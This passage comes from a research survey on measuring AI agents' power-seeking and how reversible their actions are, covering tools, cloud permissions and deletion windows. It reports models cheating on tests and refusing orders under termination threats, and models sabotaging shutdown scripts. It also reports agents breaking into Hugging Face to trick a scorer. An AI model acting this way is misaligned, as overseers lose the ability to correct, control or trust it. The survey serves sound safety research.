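Järviniemi and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with that study. Whether an unapproved action would succeed had only a small effect on whether models took it, which they consider some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive such behavior. But they often indicated this subtly, for example with a calendar entry showing that the user would meet an email's intended recipient anyway, and they don't know whether the models noticed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead varied whether the shortcut would help with a task the user had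 assigned. Models may respond to what completes their task without planning for consequences beyond it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also describe an error that can make the environment seem to matter more than it does. Suppose researchers threaten a model with replacement and keep adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they had selected a scenario where misbehavior happened to be common. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of factors and models.

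### A simulated system administrator

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested whether models seek power, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Seven models worked as administrators of a simulated Linux computer. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

The conditions combined two additions to the instructions, a threat to terminate the model if its work passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests and a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each task involved power-seeking.

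| | Without review notice | With review notice |
|---|---|---|
| Without termination threat | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| With termination threat | 1.00% | 2.14% |

These rates are 14, 7, 15 and 15 cases out of 700 tasks each, so the differences could easily be due to chance. They show no sign that the threat made power-seeking more common overall. The judge flagged every run in which the instructions explicitly told a model to seek power, so it could detect obvious cases.

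Human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 cases the judge flagged. The corrected rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the other 2,749 tasks, although the reviewers checked only a sample of them.

The highest and lowest rates both need interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro often began the next task in the queue without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute such cases to hallucination more than strategy. Grok 4 Fast tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five attempts, so it may have stopped before it had much reason to do anything it shouldn't.

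The models also reacted differently to the same threat, which the overall averages don't show. With the threat, GPT-5.2 cheated more on its tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 more often returned to earlier tasks, saying it did so to raise its pass rate. Grok 4 became more likely to refuse a security order to abandon its task.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused the security order in 60 to 70 percent of cases, with or without the threat. It argued that a genuine order would have come as a system message, not a user message, but Azarm and colleagues had no way to send a system message mid-conversation. They counted these refusals separately from power-seeking.

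### The dispute over shutdown

A similar ambiguity is central to a dispute about whether models resist shutdown. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a series of math problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

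They built a similar environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro learned, partway through the problems, that requesting the next one would shut it down. It counted as complying only if it made that request immediately, without first trying to save its answers. Each row in the table gives the results of about 1,000 runs.

| Instructions and situation | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
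| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the work is finished | 100% |

Clarifying which instruction takes priority changes the goal, while moving the shutdown to the end changes the environment. Either change was enough to remove the model's resistance to shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the resistance came from a conflict between two instructions, and that this environment provides little evidence of a desire to survive for its own sake. They also found that the model's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

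Their wording isn't a general remedy. Palisade still found some resistance with its own clarified instructions, which also worked less well in Google DeepMind's environment. But Palisade's researchers agree that much of the behavior comes from a drive to complete the task.

The remaining disagreement is about what this means for instrumental convergence. A reader commented that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its math is doing what the theory predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweigh this reasoning for now. In reply, one of the investigators distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general form, in which training has made the model protect itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow form was enough to explain the results. The reader answered that the theory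 didn't need a separate general form, since the same reasoning would apply to more and more tasks.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't require a desire to survive. But if a model resists shutdown for one task, it doesn't follow that it would do so for most tasks or override a clear order.

Evidence from outside these experiments also suggests that a model's reasons can be very specific to its task. METR and Redwood Research examined the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and found that their most common reason for joining in was to learn how their test's scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

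To test for convergence directly, researchers would have to keep the environment fixed and give a model many unrelated goals. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote eight different goals for most of their environments, including promoting American interests and speeding up technological progress. But their main analysis compares having a stated goal with having none, so it doesn't show whether the eight goals led to the same actions.

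## Measuring software environments: tools, repositories and dependencies

The general measurement procedure begins by fixing the boundary, the actor and the horizon. For a coding agent, a state might include file contents, the repository's history, any database rows, the agent's permissions and the messages it has already sent. An action is a tool call with its arguments, since the same editing tool can change a private draft or a live configuration file. The agent's conversation history could belong on either side of the boundary. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang) keeps it separate from the outside world, because a program can always cut a conversation back to an earlier point but often can't restore the world to an earlier state.

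Researchers also have to decide which details don't matter. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing changes in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project. They counted a repository as restored if it had the same latest version, files, changes waiting for the next version and markers of any unfinished merge. They ignored Git's internal logs and timestamps.

The list of actions may also change. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for servers to offer tools to language models. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. A tool may therefore change while keeping its name, and a list of an agent's options can go out of date without notice.

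### What makes a tool call reversible

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent must be able to write the state back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent changes a price in a settings file. Whether it can undo this same edit depends on the environment. If it has a saved copy and nobody has looked at the new version, it can undo the edit. If it has lost permission to write to the file, it needs an administrator. If nobody saved the old version, the old price may be lost. If customers saw the new price on a website, restoring the file doesn't change what they saw.

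Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes. With AI assistance, they assigned one to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1 | The agent restores the earlier state exactly | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2 | The agent reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | 18 (3.4%) |
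| R3 | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4 | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can change something, 57 percent are in R4, the least recoverable class. One reason is that deliberately sending content to outsiders always counts as R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards.

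These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and left two unrated. Of the other 148, his rating matched the registry's in 75 cases (about 51 percent), was higher in 67 and lower in six. The sample deliberately included every tool from the two rarest classes. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the match rate to about 74 percent.

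The disagreement was mostly about the middle of the scale. Sufi kept 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. The differences partly reflected assumptions about who might see a change and who could restore the earlier state, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page normally changes nothing, but an agent that has just read private data could put that data in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a rule for agents that have already read something, which treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless someone has approved the destination.

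The rule was tested on 2,158 recorded runs to see where it would have required approval. In 29 runs, a successful attack could be linked to a particular action, and the rule would have required approval in all 29. A simpler rule that requires approval before every write would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web requests as a way to leak data. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule would have required approval only nine more times in total than the simpler one.

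### When someone else has worked in the meantime

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery on small files. The agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the test program then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
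| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

If an agent undoes its edit to a file by restoring a saved copy, it also erases any paragraph a colleague has added since. The recovery still succeeds under the usual definition of exact return, because the file is identical to the one the agent started with. That definition works well when only the agent acts. When other people also change the file, a better target is the file as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, which resembles the inaction baseline for relative reachability. Merging reaches this target when the edits don't overlap. But if the colleague wrote the new paragraph in response to the agent's edit, it is unclear what that file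 would have contained.

The Git tests had similar results. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved version) worked in the ordinary case. During an unfinished merge, it restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

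In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its original state but also erased the colleague's row. A change to a single value was easier to undo safely, because the test program saved the old value and wrote it back only if nobody had changed that row since.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show how an undo command can fail but not how often it does. They also found that recovery can depend on details far from the tool, such as which browser is used. After someone closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

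### Tools available and calls made

Zhai and colleagues use a similar classification to describe a whole task with one number, the *reversibility ratio*:

ρ = tools that change nothing or that the agent can undo exactly / all tools available for the task

Zhai and colleagues consider users who change their instructions while an agent is working. If the agent has already sent an invitation with the wrong date, for example, it has to send a correction. They state as a corollary that, among n actions, the expected number that make such extra work unavoidable is at least (1 − ρ) × n. If a task offered all 536 tools in the MCP registry, ρ would be 0.68.

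This doesn't follow, because ρ counts the tools an agent has, while the number of costly actions depends on which calls it makes. Suppose an agent has nine tools for reading and one for sending email, so ρ is 0.9. The corollary predicts at least ten costly actions in 100 calls, but the number could be anywhere from zero, if the agent only reads, to 100, if it only sends email. The prediction would be right on average for an agent that picked its tools at random. Even then, an email needs correcting only if the new instructions conflict with it.

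StreamBench, the benchmark that Zhai and colleagues built to test their theory, also contains counterexamples. Its three simulated tasks are planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each plan starts with eight steps that either change nothing or can be undone exactly, followed by at most seven others. According to the corollary, a 15-step plan with ρ at 0.25 should have at least 11 costly steps, but these plans have at most seven.

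In the main experiment, the user contradicted the agent's first consequential action immediately after the agent took it. For example, after the agent sent a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. Zhai and colleagues compared several ways of responding to the change. Their own method, the Revision Absorber, finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be undone exactly. It makes up for that action and everything after it, keeps everything before it, and plans again from there. A language model scored the final results from 1 to 5.

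| Response to the new instructions | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the agent knew them from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Undo everything possible and start again | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

The method scored about the same overall as starting again (3.07 against 3.17), but discarded 0.8 completed steps per run instead of 11.4.

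The scores are weaker evidence that ρ measures how hard it is to adapt. Even agents that knew the instructions from the start, and so had nothing to undo, did worse as ρ fell, so something else must explain part of the decline. The gap between them and the Revision Absorber rose from 0.19 to 0.77 when costly tools first became available, then shrank to 0.44 as ρ fell further. At the two lowest ratios, the Revision Absorber scored no better than carrying on without undoing anything.

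Timing had a clearer effect. In simpler runs without a real language model, Zhai and colleagues introduced the same change at different times. The Revision Absorber discarded nothing when the change came before any costly action, and 2.1 steps on average when it came after all of them. The difference came from what the agent had already done, which ρ does not include.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to connect their own software to its models. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, classify the calls, and about 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

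This figure is consistent with the 21.5 percent in the MCP registry, which counts each tool once, however rarely anyone uses it. If an agent with one reading tool and one email tool reads 99 files and sends one email, half of its tools but only 1 percent of its calls are irreversible. The registry's figure describes what the environment offers, while Anthropic's also depends on what users ask for, which actions the model selects and which safeguards are in place.

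The estimate covers only one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file many times. The sample also includes simulations and security tests, where apparently irreversible actions may have had no real effect. Claude judged each call from its context, including the conversation up to that point, but couldn't see the rest of the customer's software, which might keep backups that make an action reversible.

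Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If each call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would lower the share of affected tasks. Anthropic couldn't check this because it had no reliable way to group API calls into sessions.

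### Looking for a way back before acting

Just before an agent makes a tool call, a program can look for a way to undo that particular call, instead of labeling each tool once. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a check for customer service agents.

In POLAR, a person first writes down which tools undo which others, and how completely. An exact inverse scores close to 1, while one that leaves a fee or some other trace scores less. Actions that use up something irreplaceable or reach the outside world score 0. When the agent proposes a series of calls, POLAR works backward from the last one, finds an inverse for each call and checks that inverse's conditions against the current records. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so steps scoring 0.99 and 0.81 give 0.81. POLAR blocks the calls if the score is below 0.80 or if any step has no inverse.

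Because people supply the inverses, POLAR avoids most of the search that makes determining reversibility as hard as planning in general, but any mistakes in those inverses carry over into its results. It never runs the inverse sequence, so it would miss a problem like the lost merge markers in Git unless someone had thought to include them.

Kang and colleagues tested six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The results were most encouraging for the airline, where the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two stronger models did worse. In the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had blocked many of its returns and exchanges, which customers may have been entitled to.

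Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In a further test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses between different tools. The airline's tools had no such inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so a program that blocked every change might have done as well. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

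### What a shell adds

Many coding agents can use a *shell*, which runs any command they type, either alongside a fixed list of tools or in place of one. A shell is hard to fit into a count of tools. An agent with nine reading tools and a shell has a reversibility ratio of 0.9 if the shell counts as irreversible, even though the shell may be able to delete everything the other nine tools can read.

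The number of possible commands is also a poor measure of what the shell adds, since many commands have the same effect. An agent that can edit files freely can already reach an enormous number of states, because it can write any text in them. The shell may add other kinds of outcomes, such as starting programs, changing who has access to a file or contacting other computers, depending on the account's permissions and the network.

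A shell also lets an agent reach distant states in fewer calls. One script can edit a thousand files in a single call, so the branching factor rises even if the agent could eventually have reached the same states with an editing tool. A human overseer who approves calls one at a time would then be approving a thousand edits at once.

A fixed list of tools can let an agent do what it could do with a shell, even if the list doesn't include one. If an agent can edit a project's files and run its tests, it can write a test that starts another program. Waghmare and Sufi make a similar point about databases, where a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, may call a function that changes something. Their classifier treats unrecognized calls as R4, and they don't claim that it can handle arbitrary code. For a shell, somebody would have to list the safe forms of each command or approve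 most commands by hand.

Changing the environment is often easier. If the agent works in a disposable copy of the project with no network access, its operator can discard the copy whatever commands the agent has run. As long as the agent stays inside the copy, the original is unchanged and nobody outside has seen the result. But many coding tasks need the network, if only to install dependencies.

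### Packages that many projects depend on

Programmers share code as *packages*, which usually depend on other packages. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped these dependencies in npm, the main registry for JavaScript, using data up to April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 others, including indirect dependencies, and about 40 *maintainers*, the people who could publish new versions. Each package could also run a script during installation with all the user's permissions, so an agent that ran one install command might run code from dozens of strangers.

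Installing a package in its usual form requires all of its dependencies, so each of the 80 packages is a landmark for that installation. On a map, by contrast, a second route to a place removes a chokepoint.

Much of the npm registry depended on packages maintained by a few people. Zimmermann and colleagues defined a maintainer's *reach* as the set of packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on any package that person maintains. Of 199,327 maintainers, 391 reached more than 10,000 packages each, up from 59 in 2015. Zimmermann and colleagues then built a group one maintainer at a time, always adding the person who most extended the group's reach. The first 20 people reached over half of npm's 676,539 packages.

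Later studies also found strong concentration. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) reports that the 1 percent of npm maintainers with the greatest reach owned an average of about 180 packages each. For PyPI, the main registry for Python, *PyPitfall* (2025) reports that 378,573 packages depended directly or indirectly on only 57,767 different packages.

Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, studied 718,750 PyPI packages as they stood in February 2026. They gave each package a maintenance score based on its recent activity, then modeled what would happen if the score changed:

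impact of a package = change in its maintenance score × number of packages that rely on it, including itself

Just 730 packages, or 0.1 percent, accounted for about 80 percent of the total impact. A package with ten dependencies counts toward the impact of all ten, so this figure doesn't mean that the 730 packages reach 80 percent of PyPI. In the npm result for 20 maintainers, each affected package counts only once.

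A small set of packages can still have many maintainers. Of the 730 packages, 311 had only one maintainer each, but the whole group had 12,255 different maintainers. However, Tsakpinis and colleagues counted the members of any organization that owned a package's repository, and some of those members may not be able to publish anything. The npm study counted only accounts with publishing rights, which better measures who could change the code that others install.

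Attackers have used such positions. In 2018, one persuaded the maintainer of an npm package called event-stream to share publishing rights, then took over the package. About 5,500 packages depended on it, and Zimmermann and colleagues found 1,165 others with at least as much reach. Developers can lock their projects to the versions they already use, which slows the spread of malicious code but also delays security fixes.

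The removal of the npm package left-pad in 2016 was an accidental test of a chokepoint. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017), it broke more than 5,000 packages, over 2 percent of npm at the time, and some of their maintainers hadn't known they depended on it. An agent that can only install packages would have been stuck, but one that can program could have replaced left-pad in minutes because it was so small. Replacing a large package, such as a web framework, would take much more work.

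## Measuring cloud infrastructure: permissions, quotas and deletion

An agent that can program may be able to replace a missing package, but it can't grant itself permission to open a company's database. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, refuses any request unless a policy allows it. Because the policies are explicit, an auditor can read them to work out much of what an agent could do, without watching the agent or knowing its goal.

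### Following the permissions

A cloud account can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are identities (people and programs), resources such as databases and encryption keys, and *roles*, which are sets of permissions that an identity can take on. An edge leads from one node to another if the first is allowed to use or change the second.

An auditor can find everything an identity can reach by starting with that identity, adding every node one edge away, and repeating this from the new nodes until a round adds nothing. *TAC* (2023) uses this *fixed-point analysis* to look for ways of gaining unintended permissions. Its graph also has a node for each permission, and 219 templates describe how permissions can flow through the graph. The method assumes that using one permission never removes another, so it can overstate what an agent could do in a single run.

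Suppose an agent's identity has direct access to six resources, including a build server. It can also take on a reporting role that gives access to four more. The build server runs with a deployment role that can change another 40, and whoever controls the server can act through that role. A list of the agent's own permissions shows six resources, but the agent can reach 50 when both roles are counted.

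Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, call this larger set the agent's *effective authority*. It includes every operation the agent can cause the system to perform on any resource, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

The agent can reach 40 of the 50 resources only through the deployment role, which makes the role a chokepoint for 80 percent of them. Withdrawing it leaves the agent with 10. If 15 of the 40 had a second route that avoided the role, withdrawing it would leave 25. These counts weight all resources equally, though, and the remaining 10 might include the only customer database.

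The owner could also lend the role to the agent for one hour a week. The agent would then reach an average of 10.2 resources over the week. But an hour is long enough for the agent to delete something permanently or create a second credential that keeps working after the hour ends.

### Which connections to remove

Most research on removing connections concerns *attack graphs*, which show how someone who controls one account could reach others. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies these graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing access in Windows networks. The nodes are accounts, computers and security groups. An edge can mean that an account administers a computer. The target is the account with the highest privileges, and both attackers and administrators use a program called BloodHound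 to find the shortest path to it.

Defenders can't remove every edge, because employees need some of them, and checking whether an edge is safe to remove takes time. If they can remove enough edges to cut off the target completely, they can quickly find the set that takes the least work by computing a minimum cut. If they can't, they have to choose the removals that hinder an attacker most. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) proved in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* that this problem is NP-hard even if all attack paths are short.

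One shortcut, the *greedy* method, is to remove the edge whose removal most hinders the attacker, then repeat. This is optimal if the graph is a tree, but it can fail when there are alternative routes. In an example from the 2021 paper, three ordinary accounts all lead to one node, from which two equally short routes lead to the target. The attacker starts from one of the three accounts at random, and the defender can remove two edges. Removing the first edge of only one route achieves nothing, because the other is still open, so the greedy method cuts off two of the accounts and leaves the third with a way through. Removing the first edge of both routes would have stopped every attack.

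The 2022 paper measured how much this matters on computer-generated networks. The simulated attacker could choose among 20 starting points, knew which edges the defender had removed, and took the path most likely to succeed. Each step had a 5 or 20 percent chance of failing. The table gives the attacker's chance of success, averaged over ten trials.

| Nodes in the network | Edges removed | Greedy choice | Best choice |
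|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 5 | 52.1% | 48.0% |
| 5,997 | 10 | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 12,001 | 5 | 37.6% | 37.3% |
| 12,001 | 10 | 37.6% | 11.7% |

With five removals, the greedy method did nearly as well as the best choice. Allowing five more barely improved its result, but greatly reduced the attacker's chances when the defender chose all ten together. A defender who tests removals one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that more removals won't help.

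Although the problem is hard in general, finding the best choice for these networks took a tenth of a second or less on average. The networks resemble trees, with few places where an attacker has more than one useful way forward. Guo and colleagues used generated networks because organizations treat maps of their real ones as sensitive, so the percentages depend on the generator and the assumed failure rates.

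Cloud permissions are also small enough to search. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) used software that systematically checks whether any sequence of permitted steps leads to a forbidden result. The software took less than a minute to detect such sequences in setups with tens of AWS accounts and hundreds of resources.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

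Many of these edges exist because people grant far more permissions than a program needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. It used each application's code to work out which permissions the application needed, then compared these with the permissions its developers had granted.

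The developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but the applications needed only 1,896. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The totals differ so much partly because some developers used wildcards, which grant every action that matches a pattern. Ten applications could perform every action on every AWS service.

Sharing permissions between functions is another cause. In 89 percent of the applications, all functions shared a single set of permissions. One task manager had five functions, each with the same six permissions, including permission to delete records, although each function needed only one of the six.

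These numbers count kinds of action rather than the resources an application can reach. But 354 of the applications also had at least one rule that applied to every resource in the account. Reading the code can miss permissions an application needs, so Yeboah-Duako and Datta added back those that fit the way each function already used a service.

Other studies compare the permissions people and programs are given with the ones they use. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, 2.4 million workers used 4 percent of their permissions over 90 days. Microsoft's earlier *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* put the figure for cloud identities at 1 percent. Both companies sell security products, and neither figure shows how many permissions could safely be removed. A 90-day record has a 75 percent chance of missing a permission that someone uses once a year. Permission to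 restore a backup may go unused for years and still be essential.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could tighten policies without blocking legitimate work. The program used each AWS role's access logs to narrow its policy, taking less than a minute per role. The new policies allowed requests that the researchers had held back for testing. This is encouraging for routine work, but it is weaker evidence about rare tasks that the logs don't include.

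### What AI agents may do

An agent often inherits its user's permissions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. This lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. But a token limited to those tools wouldn't let it fix code if the user asked for that next.

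There is little evidence about how much authority deployed agents hold. The security company Tenable (2026) found that 18 percent of organizations had over-privileged roles that AWS's AI services could take on, but this figure does not measure how many resources a typical agent can reach.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long unneeded permissions stay open in 12 controlled workflows, not in deployed agents. It counted *capability-steps*, so one permission left open for three unnecessary steps counts as three. Starting a task with every permission it needed and leaving them all open gave an average of 26 capability-steps. Granting each permission only when the task first needed it gave 13, all after the permission's last use. Granting access to everything added another 91 from permissions the task never needed.

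Withdrawing each permission immediately after its last use would bring the total to zero, but that requires knowing which use is the last. Yu and colleagues gave their program this information, which an agent working on an unfamiliar task wouldn't have.

The actions an agent is permitted to take also differ from the ones it chooses. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30 percent of cases.

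### Quotas and spending limits

A cloud *quota* usually limits how much of something an account can have at once, while a spending limit restricts the total over time. Suppose an agent may run 20 machines at a time, each costing $2 an hour, and has $5,000 for the month. The quota alone would allow 14,400 machine-hours in 30 days, but the money pays for only 2,500. If the agent runs all 20 machines, the quota limits it for the first 125 hours, and then the money runs out.

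These limits bound the reachable set only if the provider enforces them. An email warning at $5,000 does not by itself stop the agent from spending more. If the provider enforces the limit but its cost records are six hours behind, the agent can overspend by $240. The auditor also has to check who can change a limit. If the agent can raise its own quota or open a second account, the graph should include that permission. When several agents share a quota, it is a rival resource, like the other team's credits in the cloud budget task in *Instrumental Choices*.

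Quotas do little to prevent damage, since deleting a database may not use up any quota. A quota can also give an agent a reason to delete things. For example, AWS lists staying within a quota as one reason to delete encryption keys.

Parkinson and colleagues propose budgeting permissions in a similar way. An agent would start with few permissions, and each extra one would use up some of its budget for as long as the agent held it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The charge would also rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out. It would be 1.5 times the basic charge if the agent had one of these three, and 3 times if it had two. The agent could not get the third. It would see the charges while planning and could give up permissions it no longer needed, but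 a separate program would enforce the budget. Nobody has yet shown how well this works.

### Deletion with a deadline

Cloud providers often keep deleted data for a while, so a deletion can be reversible today and permanent next month. A description of the state therefore has to include how much longer the data can be recovered.

| What someone deletes | Recovery window | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
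| AWS encryption key | 7 to 30 days, normally 30 | Nothing, but the person deleting the key can choose 7 days |
| Google Cloud storage object | 7 to 90 days, normally 7 | Deleting the whole project, or having turned the window off beforehand |
| Microsoft key vault | 7 to 90 days, normally 90 | A second command to *purge* the vault, unless purge protection is on |
| AWS storage object with versioning | No fixed limit | Deleting a specific version, or a rule that removes old versions |

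The length of the window matters because someone has to notice the deletion before the window closes. If the chance of someone noticing it is 5 percent each day, the chance of noticing in time is 30 percent for a 7-day window, 79 percent for 30 days and 99 percent for 90 days.

The chance of discovering that an encryption key is still needed before it is deleted depends on how often people use it. AWS blocks a key as soon as someone schedules its deletion, and recommends setting an alarm for attempts to use it. If a service needs the key daily, the problem will probably appear within a day, but if someone needs it once a year to open an archive, the chance that they will try during a 30-day wait is only about 8 percent. After the wait, AWS generally can't recover the data that the key protected.

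An auditor also has to check who can shorten the window. Google Cloud applies a changed policy only to later deletions, so objects already deleted keep their original window. Microsoft requires separate permissions for deleting a key and purging it. If the agent has just the first permission, someone else would have to purge the key during the window. If it has both, the window doesn't protect the key from the agent unless purge protection is on. Microsoft says nobody, including Microsoft, can override the window with that setting on.

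AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* explains that in storage with versioning, an ordinary deletion only places a marker over the object, and removing the marker restores the object. Deleting a specific version is permanent, but an additional feature, Object Lock, prevents such deletions until a set period has passed.

Recovery may also leave part of the earlier state missing. Deleting a Microsoft key vault removes its role assignments, and recovering the vault restores its keys but not those assignments, so the permission graph loses some of its edges.

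### What the graph leaves out

Some permissions apply only under certain conditions. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that 55 percent of the AWS customers it studied had rules that accept requests only from trusted accounts or networks, up from 40 percent a year earlier. An auditor can count the resources an agent can reach when it meets such a condition and when it doesn't. If 12 of the 40 resources behind the deployment role accept requests only from the office network, the agent can reach 50 resources in total when it can send requests from that network and 38 when it can't.

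The graph may also omit credentials that people keep elsewhere, such as a key in a configuration file on a laptop. The graph shows what the key's owner is allowed to do, but not that the agent can read the file. Old keys are common. In Datadog's data, about 30 percent of AWS user accounts with an active access key had one that was over three years old.

An agent can also extend its reach by asking people for access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how often people would approve a harmful one. But an auditor shouldn't treat a permission as out of reach merely because someone has to approve it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also recommends accounting for the possibility that highly capable systems could manipulate poorly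 informed users into granting more access.

Finally, permissions change between measurements, sometimes without the account's owner doing anything. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a December 2021 update to a ready-made policy for AWS's own support service. AWS had meant to let the service see only descriptions of stored objects, but mistakenly gave it permission to read the objects themselves. A customer's map of permissions from the day before would have been out of date.

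## Measuring financial environments: settlement, liquidity and shared intermediaries

Reversibility in finance is mostly a matter of how much it costs to undo a transaction, which depends on the transaction's size and how far it has progressed. A trader who regrets buying shares can usually sell them again, whereas a deleted encryption key may be impossible to recover at any price.

### Taking back a trade or a payment

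Suppose an agent orders 10,000 shares by mistake. It can cancel the order at little or no cost until someone sells to it, although other traders may have seen the order and the cancellation may arrive too late. After the purchase, it has to sell the shares to get back to cash. If sellers ask $10.02 and buyers offer $10.00, it loses $200 plus fees, even if the market hasn't moved.

A settled payment is harder to reverse than a share purchase. An agent can sell unwanted shares to anyone willing to buy them, but only the recipient of a payment can return the money, and the recipient may refuse or have spent it.

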